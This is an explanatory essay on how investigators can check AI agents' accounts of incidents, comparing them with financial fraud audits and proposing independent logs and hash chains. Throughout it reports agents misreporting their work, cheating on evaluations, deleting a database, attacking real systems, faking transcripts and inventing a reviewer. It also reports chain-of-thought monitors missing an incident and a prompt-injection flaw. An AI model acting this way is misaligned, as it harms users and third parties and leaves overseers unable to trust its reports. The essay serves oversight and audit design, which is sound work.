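- *An invented explanation.* The model writes something plausible that it has not checked, and the falsehood serves no apparent aim.
- *Learned overclaiming.* Training rewarded reports that looked successful, so the model tends to write them whether or not it did the work.
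- *Falsification for a goal.* The model misstates or alters the record because this helps it complete a task.

The wording of a false report seldom shows why the agent made it. An agent might write that all tests passed because the log cut off the failures, because it assumed they would pass, because such reports scored well in training, or because it wanted to keep a reviewer from stopping it before it finished.

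### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a venture capital investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the app's live database without his permission. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that rolling back the database would not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it manually. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company had backups. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* adds that the agent made up 4,000 users and misreported test results.

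Replit confirmed the deletion, and the recovery of the data disproved the agent's claim about the rollback. The evidence for the invented users and test results is weaker, because it seems to come from Lemkin's posts. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* cites only Lemkin for the charge that the agent lied.

Lemkin thought the agent might have fabricated its answer about the rollback or not known about the recovery options. Ignorance seems more likely, since the agent had nothing obvious to gain by claiming the data was lost for good. It also admitted the deletion and called it "a catastrophic error in judgment". That confession was true, but the same system had written the false answer about the rollback, so Masad's confirmation was much better evidence.

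### False claims in ordinary work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared them with the records of the preceding work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

They also classified 339 claims that an agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The tests and the upload were real, but the agent had uploaded the changes to the wrong place.

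Madoff's staff invented the trades, whereas these agents had mostly done some real work and overstated what it achieved. An investigator who checked only whether the 225 tests had run would have trusted the report more as a result. But the 339 claims include only errors that users noticed, and users may find it harder to notice an entirely invented action than a feature that doesn't work.

Some of the errors could hardly have benefited anyone. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Another kept only the summary line of a code checker's output and reported "All clean", although the checker could print that summary even when it had found errors. The second case is partly a recording fault, because the agent had thrown away the lines that would have shown whether its report was true.

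*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' reports of agent failures and found that the agent had misrepresented its own actions in 679 of them, or 10.3%. Because this is a share of complaints, it does not give the rate for all tasks.

The most direct measurement comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a payment service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to describe the scope of their review. Each model could process all the files in a set at once. The researchers then used the transcript of each agent's tool calls to work out which files it had opened, leniently counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

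Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. The table shows what they reported in those runs, for six of the models and for all 12 together:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
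| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Auditors would call a false claim to have read every file a failure of existence, because the report lists work that never happened, and would call failing to mention the unread files a failure of completeness. Grok 4.6 rarely made the false claim but usually didn't mention the unread files, so an investigator who checked only its explicit statements would have thought it much more honest than it was.

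The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large, complicated sets of files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Several of the developers have since released newer models.

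The study also shows how a recording fault could make an agent's truthful claim of a complete review look false. Many agents handed part of the work to *subagents*, additional copies that report back to them, and some of the software stored the subagents' records separately. The researchers had to collect those records before they could tell which files the agents and subagents had read.

AI developers have acknowledged the problem in their *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and it acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model may pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

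*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents doing scientific research produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases the benchmark's creators inspected. That figure includes both made-up numbers and badly run experiments, so the rate of fabrication alone may be lower.

### Training that rewards apparent success

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause overclaiming, though they did not test this. Developers train agents partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader mostly looks at the final report, a convincing report can earn a reward even when the work is incomplete, and an honest report of the gap may score worse. Claiming to have read 200 files also takes much less work than reading them, so the incentive to overclaim grows with the length of the task.

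Another possibility is that the training tasks were too easy. An agent that always did the work during training would earn the same rewards whether it had learned to do the work or only to report it as done. The difference would appear later, when a task was long enough that an agent that had learned only to report would leave work unfinished and still report it as done. A developer could address the first problem with graders that check the work, but the second would also require harder training tasks.

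The best evidence that training causes these false accounts concerns o3, an OpenAI model. In April 2025 Transluce, an AI research lab, studied a pre-release version and found that it claimed to have taken actions it had not. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, but the company had little reason to invent a flaw in its own training.

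OpenAI tried to fix this by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, and 94% of the models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. The researchers had no version without the fix for comparison, so they could not tell whether it had helped. A model may also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one.

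### Asking a model what it did

One way to investigate an incident is to ask the model about it. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this with models that had cheated in hacking exercises by breaking the rules or going outside the task to get the answer. Five models each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of their 475 runs, according to Constantin (*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

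Some of these answers are still useful to an investigator because they correctly describe what the model did, even though they treat it as allowed. AISI thought some of the models might have misunderstood the rules. An answer that leaves out the action is a more serious problem for the investigator.

The models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes while it works, did not make up for this, because it often did not mention the cheating. For Claude Opus 4.7, this was largely because the model adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classified as cheating. But even a full chain of thought may be misleading. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, as evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer.

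Cheating and misreporting are separate behaviors, so a low rate of one does not guarantee a low rate of the other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates do not measure how often the agents falsify records.

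An incident at Anthropic in 2026 showed the danger of relying on a model's own explanation. Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's models, was attempting a hacking exercise and had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a real company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

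On 30 July Anthropic said publicly that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. The investigators had shown each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized signs of the real internet only three times, or after about 1% of its actions.

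The model also answered differently depending on who it was told would read its answers. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but this rose to 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that the environment was simulated.

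Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the model never tried to hide evidence of its actions. Its account may be best described as an invented explanation that happened to favor continuing the task. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and found that it would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

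Anthropic was investigating its own product, so its conclusions also need an outside check. It has agreed to give METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

### Records falsified to serve a goal

The clearest case of AI systems falsifying their own records took place at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym in separate, supposedly isolated environments. According to Greenblatt (2026), they used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Some of them also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

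The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the tasks as intended, so they looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. They made some entries show a different command from the one they had run. Greenblatt and two METR staff members investigated and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Redwood Research's summary, they found small-scale faking in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

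Like Madoff's staff, these agents falsified records for the reviewers they expected, but the scorer never checked how they had solved the tasks. The false entries still mattered because investigators were now relying on the same transcripts.

A second case came two weeks later, when AISI gave agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

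The agent also invented an independent reviewer. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows a member of the public warning that the code contained malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to write that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, the agent had timed the second message to look like independent feedback. Five fake Canadian suppliers confirmed McKesson & Robbins's inventory in the same way. The agent's deception failed because a human maintainer refused to approve the code.

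AISI does not know how much the agent realized it was dealing with real people. Outside researchers disagree about how to interpret the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses the human decisions behind it. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, takes the behavior more seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers with strong incentives to prevent it. Mitchell's point helps explain why the agent attacked the project, but it does less to explain the second account, since AISI had never instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

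Neither incident involved a product in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. In the other incident, AISI had removed safeguards that customers cannot remove. In both cases, the agents were pursuing the task they had been given, not an aim of their own.

The public record seems to contain no confirmed case of a commercially deployed AI system falsifying its records to serve its own aim. The closest thing to a survey is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions, many of them probably in real use. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to avoid detection, and in five it did something that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent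 effectively erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, but it compiled the list before the July incidents.

This is only weak evidence that deployed systems don't do it. METR relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, so it cannot rule out worse incidents that the companies didn't disclose or never caught. A successful falsification would not appear on any list of incidents, just as Madoff's fraud was not on any list of proven frauds in 2007.

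### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

The comparison with the frauds partly holds. An AI system's report, chain of thought and answers to later questions all come from the same model, so agreement among them is little evidence that they are true. Anthropic's first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident also resembled the SEC's habit of asking Madoff to explain his own contradictions.

Fraud investigators normally look for a motive, which can mislead them when the subject is an AI system. An agent that miscounts a list gains nothing by it, so the lack of a motive is no reason to believe its report. A false report from an agent is also not good evidence of a plan. If Wirecard's head of accounting had sent EY a false bank statement, EY could reasonably have suspected everything else he sent. A false "Done" from a coding agent justifies checking its other claims, but it is much weaker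 evidence that the agent is hiding something.

A confession is also weaker evidence when it comes from an AI system. Oliver Bellenhaus's testimony about forging Wirecard's documents is credible partly because it incriminates him, but an AI system does not risk prison by confessing. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to admit its mistakes, and the newsletter article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for five tests of *hallucination*, the invention of facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it 39.2% of the time, and another 11% of the time it admitted to a hallucination that had not happened, so about one in five of its confessions was false. The tests covered mistakes about facts, not about the model's own actions, but investigators should still check an AI system's confession before closing the case.

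Forgery is also easier for an AI system. Madoff needed programmers, who left evidence behind and had to be kept quiet. A model can write thousands of consistent log entries without help, so there is no accomplice to testify against it. Most of the agents in these studies did nothing so elaborate, though. Their reports conflicted with existing transcripts, and an automated checker built by Yang and colleagues caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims by comparing the reports with the transcripts.

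Investigators of AI incidents can sometimes test what a system would have done under different conditions. No one could test what Madoff would have done in 1992 if the SEC had called DTC, but Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from a saved point in its transcript and change the evidence it saw. From one such point, stronger signs of the real internet raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It kept taking unauthorized actions about 45% of the time either way, so its stated belief that the environment was simulated cannot fully explain its actions.

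However, reruns require access to the model, which its developer may not give investigators, and the edited transcripts cannot perfectly reproduce the original situation. The same model can also behave differently each time. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped its attack, but in most of the reruns it continued. If the original transcript had been lost, investigators relying on the reruns would have wrongly concluded that the model had continued its attack.

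## Which records of an AI system's actions are independent of it

Reruns cannot replace records from the time of the incident. Several parties may hold such records, some of which an AI system can alter far more easily than others.

Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The model runs on the servers of the company that developed it, the *model provider*. The runtime, which passes the model's requests to tools, runs on servers that the manufacturer rents from a cloud company. When an invoice for €4,200 arrives, the payment goes like this:

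1. The runtime sends the invoice and the manufacturer's instructions to the model provider.
2. The model writes some reasoning and asks to use the payment tool, giving an amount and an account number.
3. The runtime passes the request to the manufacturer's bank.
4. The bank moves the money and returns a reference number.
5. The runtime sends the reference number to the model, which adds a line to its file of paid invoices and reports that it has paid the supplier.

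### Seven records of one payment

| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter it | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | The model | The model as it writes; the manufacturer later | What the model claims to have done | Anything the model left out |
| Written reasoning | The model | The model as it writes; whoever stores it later | Sometimes the plan behind the payment | Influences the model did not write down |
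| The agent's files | The agent | The agent at any time; the manufacturer | What the agent noted for later use | Earlier versions, unless another system saves them |
| Runtime's log | The runtime | The manufacturer; the agent, if it has access | Requests to tools and the replies | What a program did after the agent started it |
| Provider's request log | The model provider | The model provider | Text the model received and produced | Whether the money moved |
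| Network and cloud logs | The manufacturer's systems and the cloud company | Administrators; the agent, if it has their passwords | When a machine contacted the bank | Usually the amount and payee, because of encryption |
| Bank's ledger | The bank | The bank | Payer, payee, amount and time | The reason for the payment |

The provider's log is good evidence of what the model asked for, because the provider's own servers produced the request. It is weaker evidence of what the bank did, because the provider sees the bank's reply only as the runtime passes it on. A faulty runtime could therefore put a false "payment complete" into the provider's log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests a related distinction, that the logs of the company running an agent might reveal more about the agent's overall behavior, and a tool provider's logs more about the tool's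 effects.

The runtime's log can miss actions too. If the agent wrote a program to pay every new invoice at midnight, the log might show only the command that started the program. The network logs would show a connection to the bank every night, and the ledger would show the payments.

The runtime's log is independent of the agent only if the agent cannot write to it or change the software that produces it. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcript entries in the July hacking test. It is safer to send each entry immediately to another machine that the agent cannot reach.

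The bank's ledger is the best evidence of whether the money moved. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) explains that such records are valuable because the service records the request as it arrives, not as the agent later reports it. But the investigator has to get the ledger entry directly from the bank, because a statement that the agent downloaded and saved is a self-produced record, like the DTC statement Madoff handed to the SEC in 1992.

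However, the ledger cannot show why a mistake happened. If the €4,200 went to a criminal's account, the entry would look the same whether the agent had invented the account number, copied it from a forged invoice or received it from an employee. The provider's log could help, because it would show whether the number was in the text the model received.

The supplier is another outside source and might be the first to notice that it has not been paid. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people were the first to report 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors missed these or reported them later.

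### Self-recording and independent recording

Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts expire after six months and have no formal standing unless the IETF takes them further. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records its own actions can produce useful data but cannot, on its own, give an outsider a record that nobody can later deny. They therefore propose that a separate auditing service collect records from the user, the agent and the outside services the agent contacts.

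A more detailed draft is Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, which proposes a standard log format. The first version, from March, did not separate agents that log their own actions from those that something else logs. In the August revision, Sharif added that distinction and tied it to five levels of trust:

- *Self-recording.* At the two lowest levels, the agent may write its own log, and the first entry should disclose this. Sharif considers such a log weaker evidence because the agent could leave out or alter its own actions.
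- *Independent recording.* At the three higher levels, a separate component should write the log and sign it with its own cryptographic key. This could be a *gateway*, a program that all the agent's requests must pass through.

Sharif also wants high-risk systems to log an authorization entry before any payment and a second entry with the result afterward. If a gateway holds the only password for the bank and logs each request before forwarding it, the agent cannot pay anyone without leaving an entry. This keeps the log complete much more reliably than asking the agent to log everything, but it fails if the agent finds another way to reach the bank.

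According to Sharif, an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of the gateway software, but the company that runs it may have a strong incentive to do so.

### Tamper-evident logs

Both drafts also use *hashes* to protect records from later changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called its hash. A tiny change to the text gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

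A tamper-evident log can link its entries with this formula:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

H is the hash function, and h(n) is the hash stored with entry n. Each hash depends on its entry and the previous hash, and so indirectly on every earlier entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, here 0, in place of a previous hash.

In this example the hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones:

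| n | Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received invoice 881 for €4,200 | H(0, entry 1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid €4,200 to account ending 3310 | H(7c1e, entry 2) | b852 |
| 3 | Reported invoice 881 as paid | H(b852, entry 3) | 19fa |

Suppose someone later changes the account number in entry 2 to one ending in 6274. Anyone who recalculates the second hash will get a different result, perhaps e40d, and see that it does not match b852.

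But a forger who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the hashes. They replace b852 with e40d, calculate H(e40d, entry 3), and store the result, say 5c93, in place of 19fa. The altered log is then consistent. An investigator can detect the change only if somebody outside the forger's control kept the old final hash, 19fa, which is enough to check all three entries.

The outside copy also has to be recent. Someone who held only b852 could check the first two entries, but the forger could still change or delete the third. If the log sends out its latest hash once an hour, up to an hour of entries is unprotected at any time.

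Sharif recommends storing a hash of each finished session in a separate system that accepts additions but no changes. Another individual draft on the IETF site proposes outside witnesses. Each witness regularly checks that nothing in the log has been changed or removed since the last check, signs the latest hash, and publishes it where the log's keeper cannot write. A rewrite of the log should then be detectable unless all the witnesses cooperate with the forger.

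Even a perfectly protected log can be false. Madoff's staff could have put each day's invented trades into a hash chain and sent the SEC the final hash every evening. This would have made it much harder to backdate trades, which they did for Avellino & Bienes, but the chain would have preserved every false trade exactly as they wrote it.

A chain cannot show that the log is complete either. If the agent makes a second payment and nobody logs it, the three entries above still link correctly. To find the missing payment, an investigator would have to start from the bank's ledger and look for each payment in the log.

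### Independence from the company

A company with an interest in the findings may still control a record that the AI system can't. If the €4,200 went to a criminal, the manufacturer might want to blame the model, and it controls the runtime's log. The model provider might prefer to blame the manufacturer's instructions, and it controls the request log.

Investigators can still compare the two companies' records where they overlap. Both logs should contain the model's request to pay, with the same amount and account number. If the entries match, neither company altered its copy on its own. A match is fairly strong evidence if the companies would like to blame each other, but weaker if both would benefit from the same false story.

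The check no longer works if one company developed the model, runs the agent and owns the servers. That company then controls the first six records in the table, and only the bank's ledger is outside its control. KPMG had a similar problem with the statements from Wirecard Bank, which Wirecard owned.

An agent can also involve more companies than the user realizes. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a customer asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. The customer needs records from all three agents to find out which one made the mistake, and each company may prefer to blame another.

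Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their system would not help if an outside service refused to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts colluded. Separate companies do sometimes collude, as with Wirecard's trustee and partners.

Whether a record is independent depends on who is under investigation. The runtime's log may be an independent record in an inquiry into the agent's behavior, if the agent could not alter it and the investigator gets it directly. In an inquiry into the manufacturer, the same log is a record that the manufacturer itself produced.

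### Records from another copy of the model

Some accounts of an agent's work come from another AI system. A subagent may report on its share of a task, or a monitoring model may summarize thousands of log entries for a human investigator. If that system is a copy of the agent's own model, its agreement with the agent is weaker evidence than it seems.

A copy of the agent that has seen only the agent's own account cannot verify that account. This is why Anthropic's monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A copy that reads the bank's ledger itself is much more useful, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. If a forged letter about new bank details fooled the agent, it would probably fool the copy too.

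A second copy may even be helping the first, much as the invented reviewer in AISI's hacking exercise vouched for the agent's malicious code.

A model from another developer would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, though both models could still miss a good forgery. Whichever model writes the summary, the investigator needs the original entries to check it. Keeping them is especially important for long tasks, because some runtimes replace older parts of the conversation with the model's own summary. If the runtime deletes the originals, the agent has in effect rewritten the record of its own work.

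### What researchers say companies should keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing public databases leave out most of what investigators need. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Outsiders could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

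They recommend that developers and the companies running agents keep three groups of records:

- *Activity logs*, which contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and version numbers. The model's written reasoning belongs here too, even though it can be misleading.
- *System documents*, including a history of changes to the model and the software around it. If the manufacturer's agent began misreading invoices the day after an update, this history would point to a possible cause.
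- *Tool records*, such as what the agent tried to do, how it got access, which errors it met, and the state of the tool before and after. For a payment, the state would include the account balance.

Incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for fuller ones. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

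*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to extend this list for attacks on agents. It recommends that companies record everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, since an attacker could plant a false account number there weeks before a payment. It also recommends recording who delegated each task, whose permissions the agent used, and how much freedom the agent had compared with what its designers intended, and storing the full text available to the model in tamper-proof form, because a malicious instruction may exist only briefly.

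The list includes the tokens that agents use to log in to services, but anyone who found a working token in a log could use it to act as the agent. Storing a hash of the token instead would often be enough to identify it.

Sidhu and colleagues add records of the organization's own decisions, such as approvals, safeguards and later changes to them. Without these records, investigators might blame a model for a payment that a manager had told it to make without review.

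These proposals would give investigators far more information, but the companies under investigation would still hold most of the records. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its logs, and they consider the completeness of incident reports an unsolved problem. A company that adopted all their suggestions should still send hashes to an outsider and expect investigators to contact the bank.

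### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act will require systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events that help identify risks, support monitoring after a system goes on sale, and let its users monitor its operation.

The provider, the company that supplies the system, must keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the system, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*. Other laws can change these periods. Providers must also give the authorities access to the logs on request, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*.

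These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the current dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
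| Systems covered by Annex I, built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Sharif's draft still gives the old date of 2 August 2026, although the August revision came out after the postponement.

An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so its logs might fall outside these rules. Even where the rules apply, they do not require anyone independent to write or hold the log. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules also do not specify what to record about tool calls, memory or delegation, and that keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for an attack that builds up slowly. Wirecard, by comparison, collapsed more than four years after the trustee's director issued the first of his false letters.

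### Privacy, cost and zero-retention contracts

An agent's logs can contain sensitive information about the people and companies it works for, such as the bank details, prices and private correspondence that might appear in a payment log. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or AI companies could also use such logs for surveillance. They suggest giving each investigator only as much access as the inquiry needs, starting with summaries or records without names, and requiring a good reason before releasing anything that identifies a person.

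Companies can also separate what they store from what they disclose. This matters because someone might attack a company just to force its secrets into an incident report, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a conversation with an outside log and keeping the text elsewhere. An investigator who later gets the text can check whether anyone has changed it since the hash was registered.

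Hashes do not always hide short texts, though. If somebody knows the payee, the format of the entry and that the payment was under €10,000, there are only about a million possible amounts. A computer can hash the entry with each amount in seconds and find the one that matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping the number secret until an investigator needs it.

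Privacy law may also require a company to delete an entry. Sharif proposes leaving a marker with the date, the reason and the original hash, so that investigators can still check the rest of the chain. A company could abuse this to destroy evidence, but the marker would show investigators when the company deleted the entry, and they could ask who requested the deletion.

The amount of storage a company needs depends heavily on how it keeps its logs. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step adds 2,000 words, and the runtime resends the whole conversation every time. A log of every full request would hold 10.1 million words (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100,000). A log that stores each addition only once would hold 200,000 words, about a fiftieth as many. From this shorter log, an investigator can still reconstruct what the model received, provided the log also records anything the runtime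 removed or summarized. The bank's ledger adds almost nothing to the company's storage, because the bank keeps it anyway.

The model provider may have no log at all. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers *zero-retention* contracts, under which they stored no inputs or outputs by default unless the law required it. Providers can still screen this traffic as it passes through, but investigators cannot examine it later.

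Customers have good reasons to want these contracts, especially if they handle medical records or trade secrets. But if the manufacturer had one, investigators would lose the only record of the model's request that the manufacturer could not alter. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who can get such contracts. That might reduce misuse, but it would not help investigate the customers who qualified.

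As a compromise, the provider could keep a hash of each request and reply while the manufacturer kept the text. The provider would then be unable to read old conversations but could detect whether the manufacturer had altered them. The contract would have to allow the provider to keep the hashes, and the manufacturer would have to preserve the text. If the manufacturer lost or deleted it, the hash would show that a request had existed but not what was in it.

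## How investigators can check an AI system's account of an incident

Auditors have detailed rules for confirming a bank balance, but investigators of AI incidents do not have such rules for their work. Sidhu and colleagues compared the existing frameworks in July 2026 and found no standardized requirements even for monitoring or reporting incidents. Audit practice suggests an order of work, and AI developers and outside researchers tried parts of it during the incidents of summer 2026.

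### An order of work

1. Preserve the records, and stop the system from writing to them.
2. List the system's claims one by one.
3. For each claim, note who wrote the evidence and who could have altered it.
4. Decide which outside parties would know the answer, and find their contact details without the system's help.
5. Get the records directly from those parties.
6. Compare in both directions, looking for each claim in the outside records and for each outside entry among the claims.
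7. Take every difference to the outside party before asking the system about it.
8. Report which claims remain unverified, and why.

Delay makes preservation much less useful, because agents may alter records before they are copied. On 5 July 2026, after agents had taken control of a software repository on its research network, OpenAI took the repository offline, preserved its storage and canceled the agents' logins. OpenAI was slower the next time, and METR had to study the agents' message board from a copy made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that hosted the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or edited messages, but could not rule it out.

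Stopping a system can also destroy evidence. OpenAI shut down and locked away the main model in the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from questioning the model or running it again. Investigators should try to keep an isolated copy that still runs. Ezell and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version and settings so that others can reconstruct what happened.

The list of claims has to be quite detailed. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of findings drawn from agents' logs, gives the example of an automated bank transfer, where an investigator may need to know what the agent submitted, where the destination account number had appeared beforehand, and which record the agent cited. A correct guess about where the number came from is not a finding, because no evidence shows the connection.

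The closest thing to an external confirmation in the summer's incidents came on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation, and had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Because the two companies had found their evidence separately, it was strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack, though it did not confirm what any particular agent had done.

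METR also tested its records for completeness. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in its transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that it had records of only a little over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so this test could not have found anything missing from both.

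Investigators should ask the outside party before they question the AI system, because the system can write a plausible explanation for almost any discrepancy, and a question reveals which one to explain. EY did the opposite when Citadelle denied holding Wirecard's money. When investigators do question the system, they should use a copy and save every question and answer. Anthropic found that a model often answered "What's going on?" differently from a pointed question about whether it was on the real internet. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended similar care with people after finding that examiners had kept no clear record of an important conversation with Madoff.

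### An invented example: 412 payments

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent reports that it made 412 payments to suppliers in June. One supplier complains that its money never came, so an investigator gets the June ledger directly from the bank. (All the details of this example are invented.)

The ledger contains 414 payments, and the agent's list contains 412. The investigator matches them by date, amount, account number and invoice number, and finds 409 payments that appear in both. Three payments on the list are missing from the ledger, and five payments in the ledger are missing from the list. Comparing only the totals would have shown a difference of two payments and missed most of these discrepancies.

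The investigator then asks the bank about all eight:

| Amount | Agent's list for June | Bank's records | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,900 | Paid late on 30 June | Paid early on 1 July | The agent's clock was two hours behind the bank's |
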